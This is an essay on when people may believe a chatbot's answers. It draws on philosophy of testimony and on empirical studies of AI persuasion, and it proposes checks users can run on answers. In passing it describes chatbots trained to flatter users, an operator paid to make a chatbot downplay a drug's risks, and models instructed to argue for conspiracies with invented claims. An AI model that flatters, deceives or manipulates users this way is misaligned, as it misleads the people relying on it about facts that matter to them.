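The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long-running dispute about when hearers may believe what people tell them. *Reductionists* hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on testimony. *Non-reductionists* hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt.

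The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker defends a version of reductionism that resembles the two checks. DuVall (2026) explains in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that Fricker calls speakers trustworthy on a given occasion if they are sincere and competent. Hearers judge this by looking for the best explanation of what the speaker said. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, the best explanation may be that she is joking, that she is confused, or that there were flying saucers.

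If the chatbot can't be sincere, the woman needs another explanation for its answer. She might suppose that the training text often mentions this drug interaction, so the model probably learned it correctly. But a strict reductionist would ask how she knows that without relying on testimony. Comparing the chatbot's earlier answers with the leaflets in her medicine boxes wouldn't be enough, because leaflets are testimony too. Critics of reductionism similarly object that nobody has time to confirm much of what they learn from other people. Michaelian and Shieber add that people are too bad at spotting lies to have the grounds that reductionists demand.

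Non-reductionists avoid this problem. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer. Sperber and colleagues cite the philosopher Tyler Burge's principle that people are entitled to accept what a speaker presents as true if they understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. If the chatbot counts as presenting its answer as true, the woman is entitled to believe it straight away. Knowing that chatbots hallucinate would give her a reason to doubt it, though perhaps a weak one if the interaction is well known.

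However, the usual arguments for this entitlement are about people. Thomas Reid, who defended it in the eighteenth century, thought God had given humans a disposition to speak the truth and another to believe what they hear. Later philosophers argued that a shared language could not have developed unless most statements were true. Neither argument applies well to a machine that learned the language from existing text.

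The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to non-reductionism with a case that is closer to using a chatbot for the first time. Aliens drop a notebook, seemingly in English, containing a report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person who finds the notebook has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be irrational.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists the speaker's ability to deceive first among the arguments for requiring grounds. If a model can't deceive anyone, this argument doesn't apply to the model itself. But the woman would still need protection from its mistakes, and from anyone who had instructed it to recommend a particular painkiller. DuVall concludes that a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, but that neither side's position in the dispute justifies believing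 something merely because a model said it.

### What the speaker has to contribute

Burge and others hold the *transmission view*, which says that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has. Burge compares testimony to memory, which preserves what someone learned earlier.

If the transmission view is right, the woman can gain knowledge from the chatbot's testimony only if the chatbot knows that the drugs interact. A model without beliefs has no knowledge to pass on. The knowledge might instead come from the pharmacologists whose work is in the training text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that this history supports a model's answer only if corrections survive training. It predicts that training preserves general patterns more consistently than details of who said something or what later cast doubt on it. For example, a model might repeat an old warning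 that a better trial had shown to be mistaken, because more of the text contains the warning.

Lackey rejects the transmission view with the example of Stella, a creationist teacher. Stella has read the textbooks and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it. Her pupils can still come to know it from her. For Lackey, the speaker must report reliably, whatever the speaker believes, and the hearer must have enough reason to make relying on the speaker rational. The second condition rules out gaining knowledge from the aliens' notebook.

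The chatbot resembles Stella, because it can reproduce what the textbooks contain without believing it. If it is reliable about drug interactions and the woman has some reason to think so, she meets conditions like Lackey's. Lackey still wouldn't call this testimony. Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions and motives. Stella presumably keeps to the textbook because she takes her job seriously, whereas the chatbot's reliability must have a different source.

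Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend the *assurance view*, which depends most on the speaker's intentions. On this view, a friend who tells you that the ice-cream shop is open guarantees that it is and takes responsibility for the claim's truth. You gain a reason to believe the claim by recognising that your friend means to give you one. An assurance has to be intentional, whereas a fingerprint in the shop is evidence that somebody was there whether or not they meant to leave it.

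A chatbot without intentions can't give an assurance, so the woman has nobody's word that the combination is unsafe. That may not affect what she knows. Lackey imagines someone called Evelyn overhearing the friend's remark about the ice-cream shop. The friend has assured you and not Evelyn, but if you both know the same things about the friend, your belief seems no better supported than hers. The woman is in much the same position as Evelyn, and she can learn from the chatbot's answer if it is reliable.

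*The epistemology of testimonial trust* describes a dilemma for the assurance view. If assurances give people reasons to believe even when the speaker is unreliable, then trust seems to create support out of nothing. If they do so only when the speaker is reliable, then the speaker's reliability seems to provide all the support. An assurance can still be useful evidence when the speaker would suffer for being wrong, as when a confident statement puts their reputation at stake. But it is then a reason to think the speaker is reliable, and a hearer might also have reasons to think a machine is reliable.

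### Instruments, proxies and characters

People already learn from machines without treating their output as testimony. The woman reading her blood-pressure monitor needs to know only that it works. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg distinguishes beliefs formed this way from testimony, which he limits to sources that people can hold to standards of rationality and responsibility. If a computer gives false information, Goldberg writes in a passage Freiman quotes, "we will blame the programmer, or our use of the program" and not the computer. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models might also be indicators, like reliable clocks, rather than informants.

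The comparison with instruments has limits. A monitor measures one thing, and its manufacturer can test it against a better monitor. A chatbot can be accurate about common drugs but very inaccurate about rare ones, and its answer may change with the user's wording. Its output also looks like something a person would say, so people are more likely to mistake it for advice than they would a pressure reading.

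Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making a statement when nobody is making one. Passengers who find out that an announcement is automated can still reasonably believe it. A talk at the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) applied the same label to Siri and ChatGPT.

Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it over a loudspeaker, but not when a computer does. It has the same function, and passengers learn the same thing from it. They introduced the term *quasi-testimony* for such cases. Freiman has since proposed *AI-testimony*, which must meet three conditions:

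- the output states a proposition, or lets the hearer infer one
- an AI generates it, and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved
- receiving it feels similar to receiving human testimony

The answer about the painkiller meets all three. But Freiman's definition counts anyone who gets a true proposition this way as gaining knowledge, without requiring the system to be reliable. As worded, it would make a lucky hallucination a source of knowledge. It is more useful for describing a kind of source than for deciding when to believe one.

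Another approach attributes the chatbot's statements to somebody else. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to the request an eight-year-old girl makes when her father sends her to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request. Nickel allows that responsibility for a machine's speech may lie with a person, a company or nobody. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that an ordinary chatbot conversation has no clear equivalent of the father, because nobody at the company has thought of the particular answer. The idea fits better when an organisation endorses a system's output in advance, as a police department might when it uses AI to issue traffic fines. If a hospital endorsed its chatbot's advice in the same way, the woman could treat the answer as the hospital's.

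Many theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's words are meaningless, because no speaker means anything by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend that conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that the words have no literal meaning but argues that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. Users imagine that a character is speaking, and the words have meaning within that game.

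Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he saw her request as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play. She could be moved by the conversation, and want privacy for it, without believing the program was a person.

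People can also learn about the real world through make-believe. A calculator doesn't mean anything by "4", but people can treat it as an answer because the calculator's outputs systematically match the correct sums. In the same way, the woman can imagine a character who knows about medicines, and she learns something if the model behind the character is reliable. The character's kindness is no evidence that the model is reliable, just as an actor's bedside manner is no reason to follow the medical advice in a play. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* discusses a similar account by Ruyant and adds that the same words can be correct within the make-believe and false about the world.

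Williams and Bayne complain that, on Mallory's account, a modern chatbot differs from a calculator only in how convincing it is. They think a chatbot is actually closer to being a speaker than a calculator is.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for being able to assert something. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are there to be true or informative, and those it interacts with must be able to sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. A model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement, because its outputs only have to be probable. Training a model to be correct may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the model would still fail the second requirement.

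According to Williams and Bayne, a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for the chatbot itself. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. These reports don't punish the thermometer, because it has no interests to harm.

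*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It holds that asserting something is an action, and that only a moral agent can answer for an action. On this view, a machine can't answer for the quality of the reasons it seems to give, just as it can't take the blame for harm it causes.

Almotahari argues that language models can't assert because they can't have a certain kind of goodwill. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls *discursive respect*, a disposition to take proper account of what the listener is trying to find out and to act accordingly. This is close to benevolence in Sperber and colleagues' sense. Almotahari argues that a listener who receives such respect owes it in return, since otherwise the listener would be taking advantage of the speaker. People don't owe this respect to language models, so the models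 can't have it. Without it they can't cooperate, and assertion in its central form requires the ability to cooperate.

The argument's weak point is its claim about what people owe. Someone who thinks users owe a model nothing probably thinks so because they already assume the model has no attitude towards them, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that assumption.

Williams and Bayne think the case that chatbots make assertions is stronger than these objections suggest. Chatbots can switch between stating facts and writing fiction, and people complain about hallucinations only when a chatbot seems to be stating facts. Chatbots also defend and explain their statements, and retract them when challenged, though they often retract correct ones too.

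Williams and Bayne treat assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has some of what assertion requires, such as a partial grasp of the words and some ability to learn from correction. They call this *proto-assertion* and say chatbots do it too, though with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. Something in these models therefore plays part of the role that belief plays in people. The experiment doesn't show that a model wants its user to have true beliefs, which is what the benevolence check tests.

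### The charge of bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), argue that a chatbot's false statements are bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations, because the program can't care about truth and its designers built it to produce text that looks like an attempt to state it. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains that a liar has to care about the truth enough to hide it. Since bullshit needn't be false, the label would also apply to the chatbot's correct answer about the painkiller.

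The charge fits Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument that models draw true and false sentences from the same probability distribution. Developers can adjust how randomly a model chooses tokens, but that doesn't add a test for truth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that larger models only estimate the probabilities better, and that access to documents makes a model more convincing but no more knowledgeable.

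But research on calibration suggests that the probabilities can depend on what is true. If developers reward correct answers during training, those answers become more probable. Marks and Tegmark's experiment also suggests that a model's internal representation of truth can affect its output.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. Frankfurt's definition supports this. In a passage quoted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he says that bullshitters may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but necessarily try to deceive people about what they are up to. A program that doesn't try to do anything can't meet this condition. Its designers could meet it if they claimed that a system built to sound right was built to be accurate, but then the charge of bullshit would apply to them and not to the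 program.

The word matters less than whether some models are more indifferent to truth than others, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that some are. Butlin and Viebahn's idea of a descriptive function also suggests this, because developers can train one model mainly to be correct and another mainly to please. A listener could usefully tell these two apart even if neither intends anything.

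### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by what happens when each fails. In words Freiman quotes, "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Someone who relies on an alarm clock will be disappointed if it doesn't ring, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. Richard Holton similarly describes trusting people as relying on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail us. Karen Jones, who developed Baier's account, says that nobody can have this attitude towards machinery.

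If they are right, the woman can rely on the chatbot but can't trust it. People may already treat machines this way to some extent, since participants in one financial experiment showed betrayal aversion towards human advisers but not algorithmic ones. But the distinction is about which attitudes make sense, and people don't always hold those. For example, those who described a sycophantic chatbot as "honest" were praising it as they would a person.

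Some philosophers think that trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it. Someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse trusts the people who built and maintain it. The woman could only have been disappointed in the chatbot if it had given her a wrong answer by accident, but she would have had good reason to feel betrayed by its maker if the maker had taken money from a drug company to change the answer.

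### Which check each view leaves

The table shows what the woman could still check if each view were correct.

| View | What the chatbot's answer is | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Models as indicators** (Almotahari) | Something like a reading on an instrument | The model's competence |
| **Fictionalism** (Mallory) | A line from an imaginary character | The model's competence |
| **Artificial speech as proxy speech** (Nickel) | The statement of a person or company, or of nobody | The competence and motives of whoever is responsible |
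| **AI-testimony** (Freiman) | A machine's output for which people are responsible | The model's competence and its makers' motives |
| **Proto-assertion** (Williams and Bayne) | A partial assertion | The model's competence and, to some extent, its own aims |

Goldberg's view belongs between the first and fourth rows, because he treats a computer as an instrument but blames the people behind it when it goes wrong. On the assurance view, the woman has only the model's reliability to check, unless a person or an organisation guarantees the answer.

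The simplest case for checking only competence comes from *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, adopt this approach. They argue that an AI system needn't understand truth or have intentions, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. But they also want systems to behave in epistemically virtuous ways and to share their users' goals, so they evidently don't think a good record of accuracy is enough. (They work at Google, which has an interest in people trusting its models.)

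A record of accuracy isn't enough because it covers only past answers. Suppose a chatbot has answered 99% of questions about drug interactions correctly, and a painkiller manufacturer then pays its operator to play down the risks of one product. The record no longer shows how far to believe the chatbot about that product. So even a listener who cares only about reliability has a reason to ask what the operator stands to gain.

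Checking whether the makers mean well, rather than the model, helps with hidden interests, but it helps less when the model has been trained to please. A company can sincerely want its chatbot to tell the truth and still train it on ratings that reward agreement. The woman could then learn little about the answer on her screen from the company's good intentions.

She would learn more by finding out what the training rewarded. That question has an answer whether or not the model can testify, and the answer serves much of the purpose of the benevolence check. Listeners care whether a person intends to tell the truth largely because that intention makes the person's statements depend on the facts, even when a lie would be more welcome or more profitable. Training can produce or weaken that dependence in a model.

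## Whether apparent neutrality earns trust, and what can be checked instead

Most users can't find out what a chatbot's training rewarded. They have to judge it by what they can see, and they can't see anything it stands to gain. Maynard argues that this helps conversational AI get past people's usual defences.

### A hypothesis about missing warning signs

In Maynard's account, people look for reasons to doubt a message and accept it if they notice none. The reason may be a motive, such as a commission, or something in the speaker's manner, such as hesitation. A chatbot seldom shows either. It writes fluently, responds to the user's exact question and never seems tired. In a person, these qualities take knowledge and effort, so they are some evidence of competence and goodwill. A language model produces them easily, whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals"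 because the model really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities are poor evidence of anything else.

People already ignore many claims that take little effort to make, such as a café's boast that its coffee is the best in town. Maynard thinks they do so because they can see that boasting is easy and that the café wants their money. A chatbot's answer takes just as little effort to produce, but it looks as if someone had worked on it carefully.

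Maynard describes the framework as "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming". It should apply least when users have been warned, face a serious decision, know the subject, have often caught the chatbot making errors or are comparing several sources. The woman asking about a painkiller may therefore be more careful than someone who asks who invented aspirin. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use chatbots more and trust themselves to notice mistakes. But people learned to be sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century, and they may learn to judge chatbots better too.

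When an AI shows no motive, people might see its neutrality as a merit and trust it more than a person, or they might simply have no reason to suspect it. In the first case, telling people that a message comes from an AI should make it more persuasive. In the second, the label may change nothing, but evidence of a motive should make the message less persuasive.

### Whether people think AI is neutral

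In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose that people who distrust other people turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. They asked 55 Colombian students to choose between consulting an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in 30 situations. The students chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%, and they preferred the chatbot mainly for factual questions. In the three situations that the researchers examined most closely, students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot.

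This is weak evidence about neutrality because the researchers didn't ask whether the chatbot seemed neutral, and a student who distrusted all three kinds of human had only machines left to choose from. The statistical models also predicted the choices poorly. Given one student who chose the chatbot and one who didn't, the models rated the first as the more likely to choose it only 54% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

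Apparent ability seems to matter more to users than a friendly manner. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 and, for about half of them, varied how warm and how competent the chatbot seemed. On a seven-point scale, trust was 2.3 points higher for the most competent version than for the least competent, and 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the least warm. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no significant effect on that. The comparison may overstate the effect of competence, because the least competent version was also much less useful. None of the versions had a visible motive, so the experiment can't show how users would have reacted to one.

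*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) measured how neutral a chatbot seemed to people who debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with it. The chatbot always had the same instructions and argued against the theory. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To the researchers' surprise, participants who thought it was an AI rated it as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. Their confidence in the theory also fell less, by about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 13 among those who thought it was a person.

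The measured gap may be too large, because the researchers excluded 87 people, roughly a third of the group, who doubted that they had talked to a human. Those who remained may have been more trusting. Participants also rated neutrality after the debate, so some may have called their partner neutral because it had persuaded them. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, people who regarded machines as objective changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). Apparent neutrality may therefore help with some users, although the AI label did not make the partner seem neutral to the group as a whole.

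### What the label "AI" changes

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot presented as an AI and the same chatbot presented as an "expert". Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, and GPT-4o argued against it. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. At least 45% of the people with an "expert" took it for a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Allowing for those suspicions didn't change the result.

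Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because people are more careful about health and have become warier of chatbots. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* tested written messages about public policy, and its result was closer to that of Boissin and colleagues. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. An AI label made them 1.0 point less persuasive than a human label did, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that AI labels made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

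The AI label did not make a message more persuasive in any of these studies, so they don't support the idea that people treat an AI's neutrality as a merit. They are a much weaker test of whether a missing motive matters, because the experts, students and journalists the AI was compared with had nothing visible to gain either.

DiGiuseppe and Robison came closer to a proper test by warning some people of political slant in ChatGPT. The strongest warning reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Among people who had firmly held a mistaken economic belief, 34.4% gave it up completely when they saw no warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest one. Apparent neutrality evidently made ChatGPT more persuasive, but ChatGPT kept most of its influence even after the strongest warning.

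In experiments, people likewise resist a chatbot more when they are told it has been instructed to persuade them. But some warnings cover more than motive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a general warning that models "sometimes make honest mistakes" and can have motives beyond accuracy. Either part could have made participants more careful.

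### Persuasion by facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how far belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 100, in their first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
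| **Original** | 10.9 |
| **Participants knew that the AI would try to change their mind** | 9.1 |
| **The researchers presented it as a debate** | 11.9 |
| **The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade** | 11.6 |
| **The AI had instructions to be brief** | 13.8 |
| **The AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning** | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. When asked what had persuaded them, most people who had changed their minds mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned trustworthiness or expertise. People who trusted AI more changed their minds slightly more, by about two points for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale across three experiments. But even people with fairly low trust shifted their beliefs over 10 points more than a control group did.

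Neutrality could still matter despite these results. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, and a 28% reduction like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found would have been about three points. The researchers also asked what was persuasive about "the AI's comments", which invites answers about content. If Maynard is right that people accept a message when nothing makes them suspicious, we wouldn't expect them to mention the absence of a motive. The comparison between versions is better evidence than the participants' explanations, and it shows that a trustworthy manner can't replace evidence.

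People can also be persuaded by evidence without checking it. The original conversations contained about 26 factual claims on average, far more than most people would look up before answering the next question. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows why this is dangerous. Given the right instructions, a model can also support a false conclusion with misleading or invented arguments.

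### Whether people can rely on judging the content

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are well protected against such arguments. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Mercier for its podcast, Mercier's 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* argues that people are good at working out whom to trust, that mass persuasion rarely changes public opinion much, and that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy. Costello and colleagues' results partly fit this view, since participants responded to arguments but hardly at all to appeals without them.

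Kubsch replies that Mercier is right about human speakers, who risk their reputations and have interests that listeners can consider. Training on what people prefer makes a chatbot sound like a trustworthy speaker, but it lacks those constraints. Users then tend to imagine an expert behind the words and judge that imaginary person. Someone who thinks of science as certain and technical may imagine an authority they have no standing to question, while someone with bad experiences of science may reject a correct answer because it sounds scientific. Kubsch thinks users should instead judge the content, as far as their knowledge allows.

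Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The correct answer is that some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound as it deforms against the floor. If the chatbot says that each bounce "uses up" energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will notice the mistake at once. But the chatbot might say that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the rising ball and so dissipates some of its energy. That sounds like physics and doesn't obviously contradict what the student remembers. To find the mistake, the student has to work out that the ball regains on the way down the kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up.

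A student who can't get that far can still notice that the explanation doesn't connect with anything they know. Kubsch thinks they should then leave the question open and ask someone, rather than accept the explanation because its terminology sounds confident. This willingness to act on a doubt is separate from knowledge, because a student may have the doubt and ignore it. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet properly tested this willingness in cases where an AI is confidently wrong.

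The disagreement matters most on subjects that people know little about. A false claim about the painkiller may not contradict anything the woman believes, so relying on Mercier's argument would do little to protect her. If she followed Kubsch's advice, she would at least go to a pharmacist.

### Checks that need no motive

Magnus (2024), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem for those strategies. One response is to assume a motive, as Gulati and Oliver (2026) do in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* when they recommend thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson who works for the organisation that deploys it. That could help with hidden advertising but not with honest mistakes. A user who discounted every answer equally would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The checks in the table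 can help whether or not anyone has a motive.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare the answer with what you know** | Claims that contradict your knowledge | Errors that fit a misconception or lie beyond your knowledge |
| **Test the chatbot on the same topic** | Frequent errors | Rare errors and later changes to the chatbot |
| **Open the references** | Invented or misreported sources | Relevant sources that the chatbot left out |
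| **Ask again in a new conversation** | Guesses that vary | Errors that the model repeats |
| **Ask a different source** | Errors and slants that the sources don't share | Errors and slants that they do share |
| **Write down your own answer first** | Disagreements you might otherwise overlook | Errors that you and the chatbot share |

*Comparing an answer with what you know* takes almost no effort. Kubsch cites experiments in which people read more slowly when a claim contradicted their knowledge, even when their task was to ignore the contradiction. But noticing contradictions isn't enough on unfamiliar subjects, which may be why participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were so poor at spotting a model's wrong answers.

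Testing the chatbot takes more work than people may expect. Suppose the woman asks it ten questions about medicines, looks up the answers, and finds that it got all ten right. A chatbot that gets 10% of such questions wrong would still have a 35% chance of doing this (0.9¹⁰). She would need 29 right answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and about 300 to do the same for an error rate of 1%. The questions would also have to be about drugs roughly as common as hers.

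She would do better to find an audit by someone with more time and expertise. Kubsch cites one in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe. In the earlier example, she should phone the pharmacist whenever the chance of error is above 10%, so an average in that range doesn't justify skipping the call.

*Opening references* can be a quick check when many are invented. In an audit that Kubsch cites, 44.5% of references were fabricated. At that rate, someone who opens three at random has an 83% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.555³). If a chatbot can search the web, its references are more likely to exist, and the user has to read them to see whether they support the claim, which is slower. Kubsch also recommends *lateral reading*, which means leaving the page to see what other sources say about it.

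*Asking again* is a better test when a question has many possible answers. A model that picks a person's birthday at random will give the same date three times in a row about once in 133,000 attempts. A model that guesses at random between "safe" and "unsafe" will give the same verdict three times in a row a quarter of the time. Three matching dates are therefore much stronger evidence that the model isn't guessing than three matching verdicts. The woman could improve the test by asking which painkillers people on her tablets should avoid, since a guessing model is less likely to give the same list each time. She should start a new conversation each time, because questioning an answer in the same one can lead a model to abandon it even if it was correct. However, real models don't choose every possible answer equally often, and one that has learned a common mistake may repeat it every time.

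*Asking a different source* helps to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first source's. Two chatbots may have learned the same error from the same web pages, while a pharmacist can consult a current drug reference. Calling the pharmacist takes little effort compared with the harm from the wrong painkiller, but it would take a lot if she called about every question.

*Writing down an answer first* is a form of what researchers call cognitive forcing, where a system makes users think before it shows them its output. Someone who has committed to an answer is less likely to adopt the chatbot's view without noticing. According to Kubsch, studies of such prompts have had the same mixed results as studies of confidence displays. A prompt in an app also stops helping once the user switches to another app. The woman would gain little from this check because she has no idea whether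 the painkiller is safe, so comparing her guess with the chatbot's answer would tell her nothing.

### Using a model as the checker

Users who can't judge an answer themselves may want to ask another model to do it. Kubsch points out that they must then decide whether to believe the second model, and that asking a third only postpones the decision.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* describes a more specific problem. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, for example of the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For an estimate of 75%, the interval should be about

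2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points wide. When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

In the group chat, the same models mostly failed to use that ability. When the source disagreed with the other three, impossible statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that an interval was suspiciously narrow but still gave the source significant weight. Some flaws were also hard to find in isolation. When a p-value was too small for the test to produce, no model caught the error more than 23% of the time.

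The researchers tried to fix this with instructions. Telling the models to evaluate all the sources critically made almost no difference. A checklist that named the exact flaws worked for some models, but also made them rely less on valid statistics. The table shows how far two of the models followed the dissenting source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
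|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5, impossible statistics** | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5, valid statistics** | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| **GPT-5.4, impossible statistics** | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| **GPT-5.4, valid statistics** | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The researchers call the result "blanket skepticism", which seems too harsh for these two models, since both discounted the impossible statistics much more than the valid ones. But in three of the other models, the checklist did not noticeably reduce reliance on impossible statistics. A user would also have to know which flaws to list. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may do better.

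Giving a model one claim at a time therefore seems safer than asking it to weigh several sources. But when the researchers asked for a statistical review of single claims, all six models criticised every valid claim too. A model's objection is weak evidence of a problem unless it is specific enough for the user to check, such as an objection about the width of a confidence interval.
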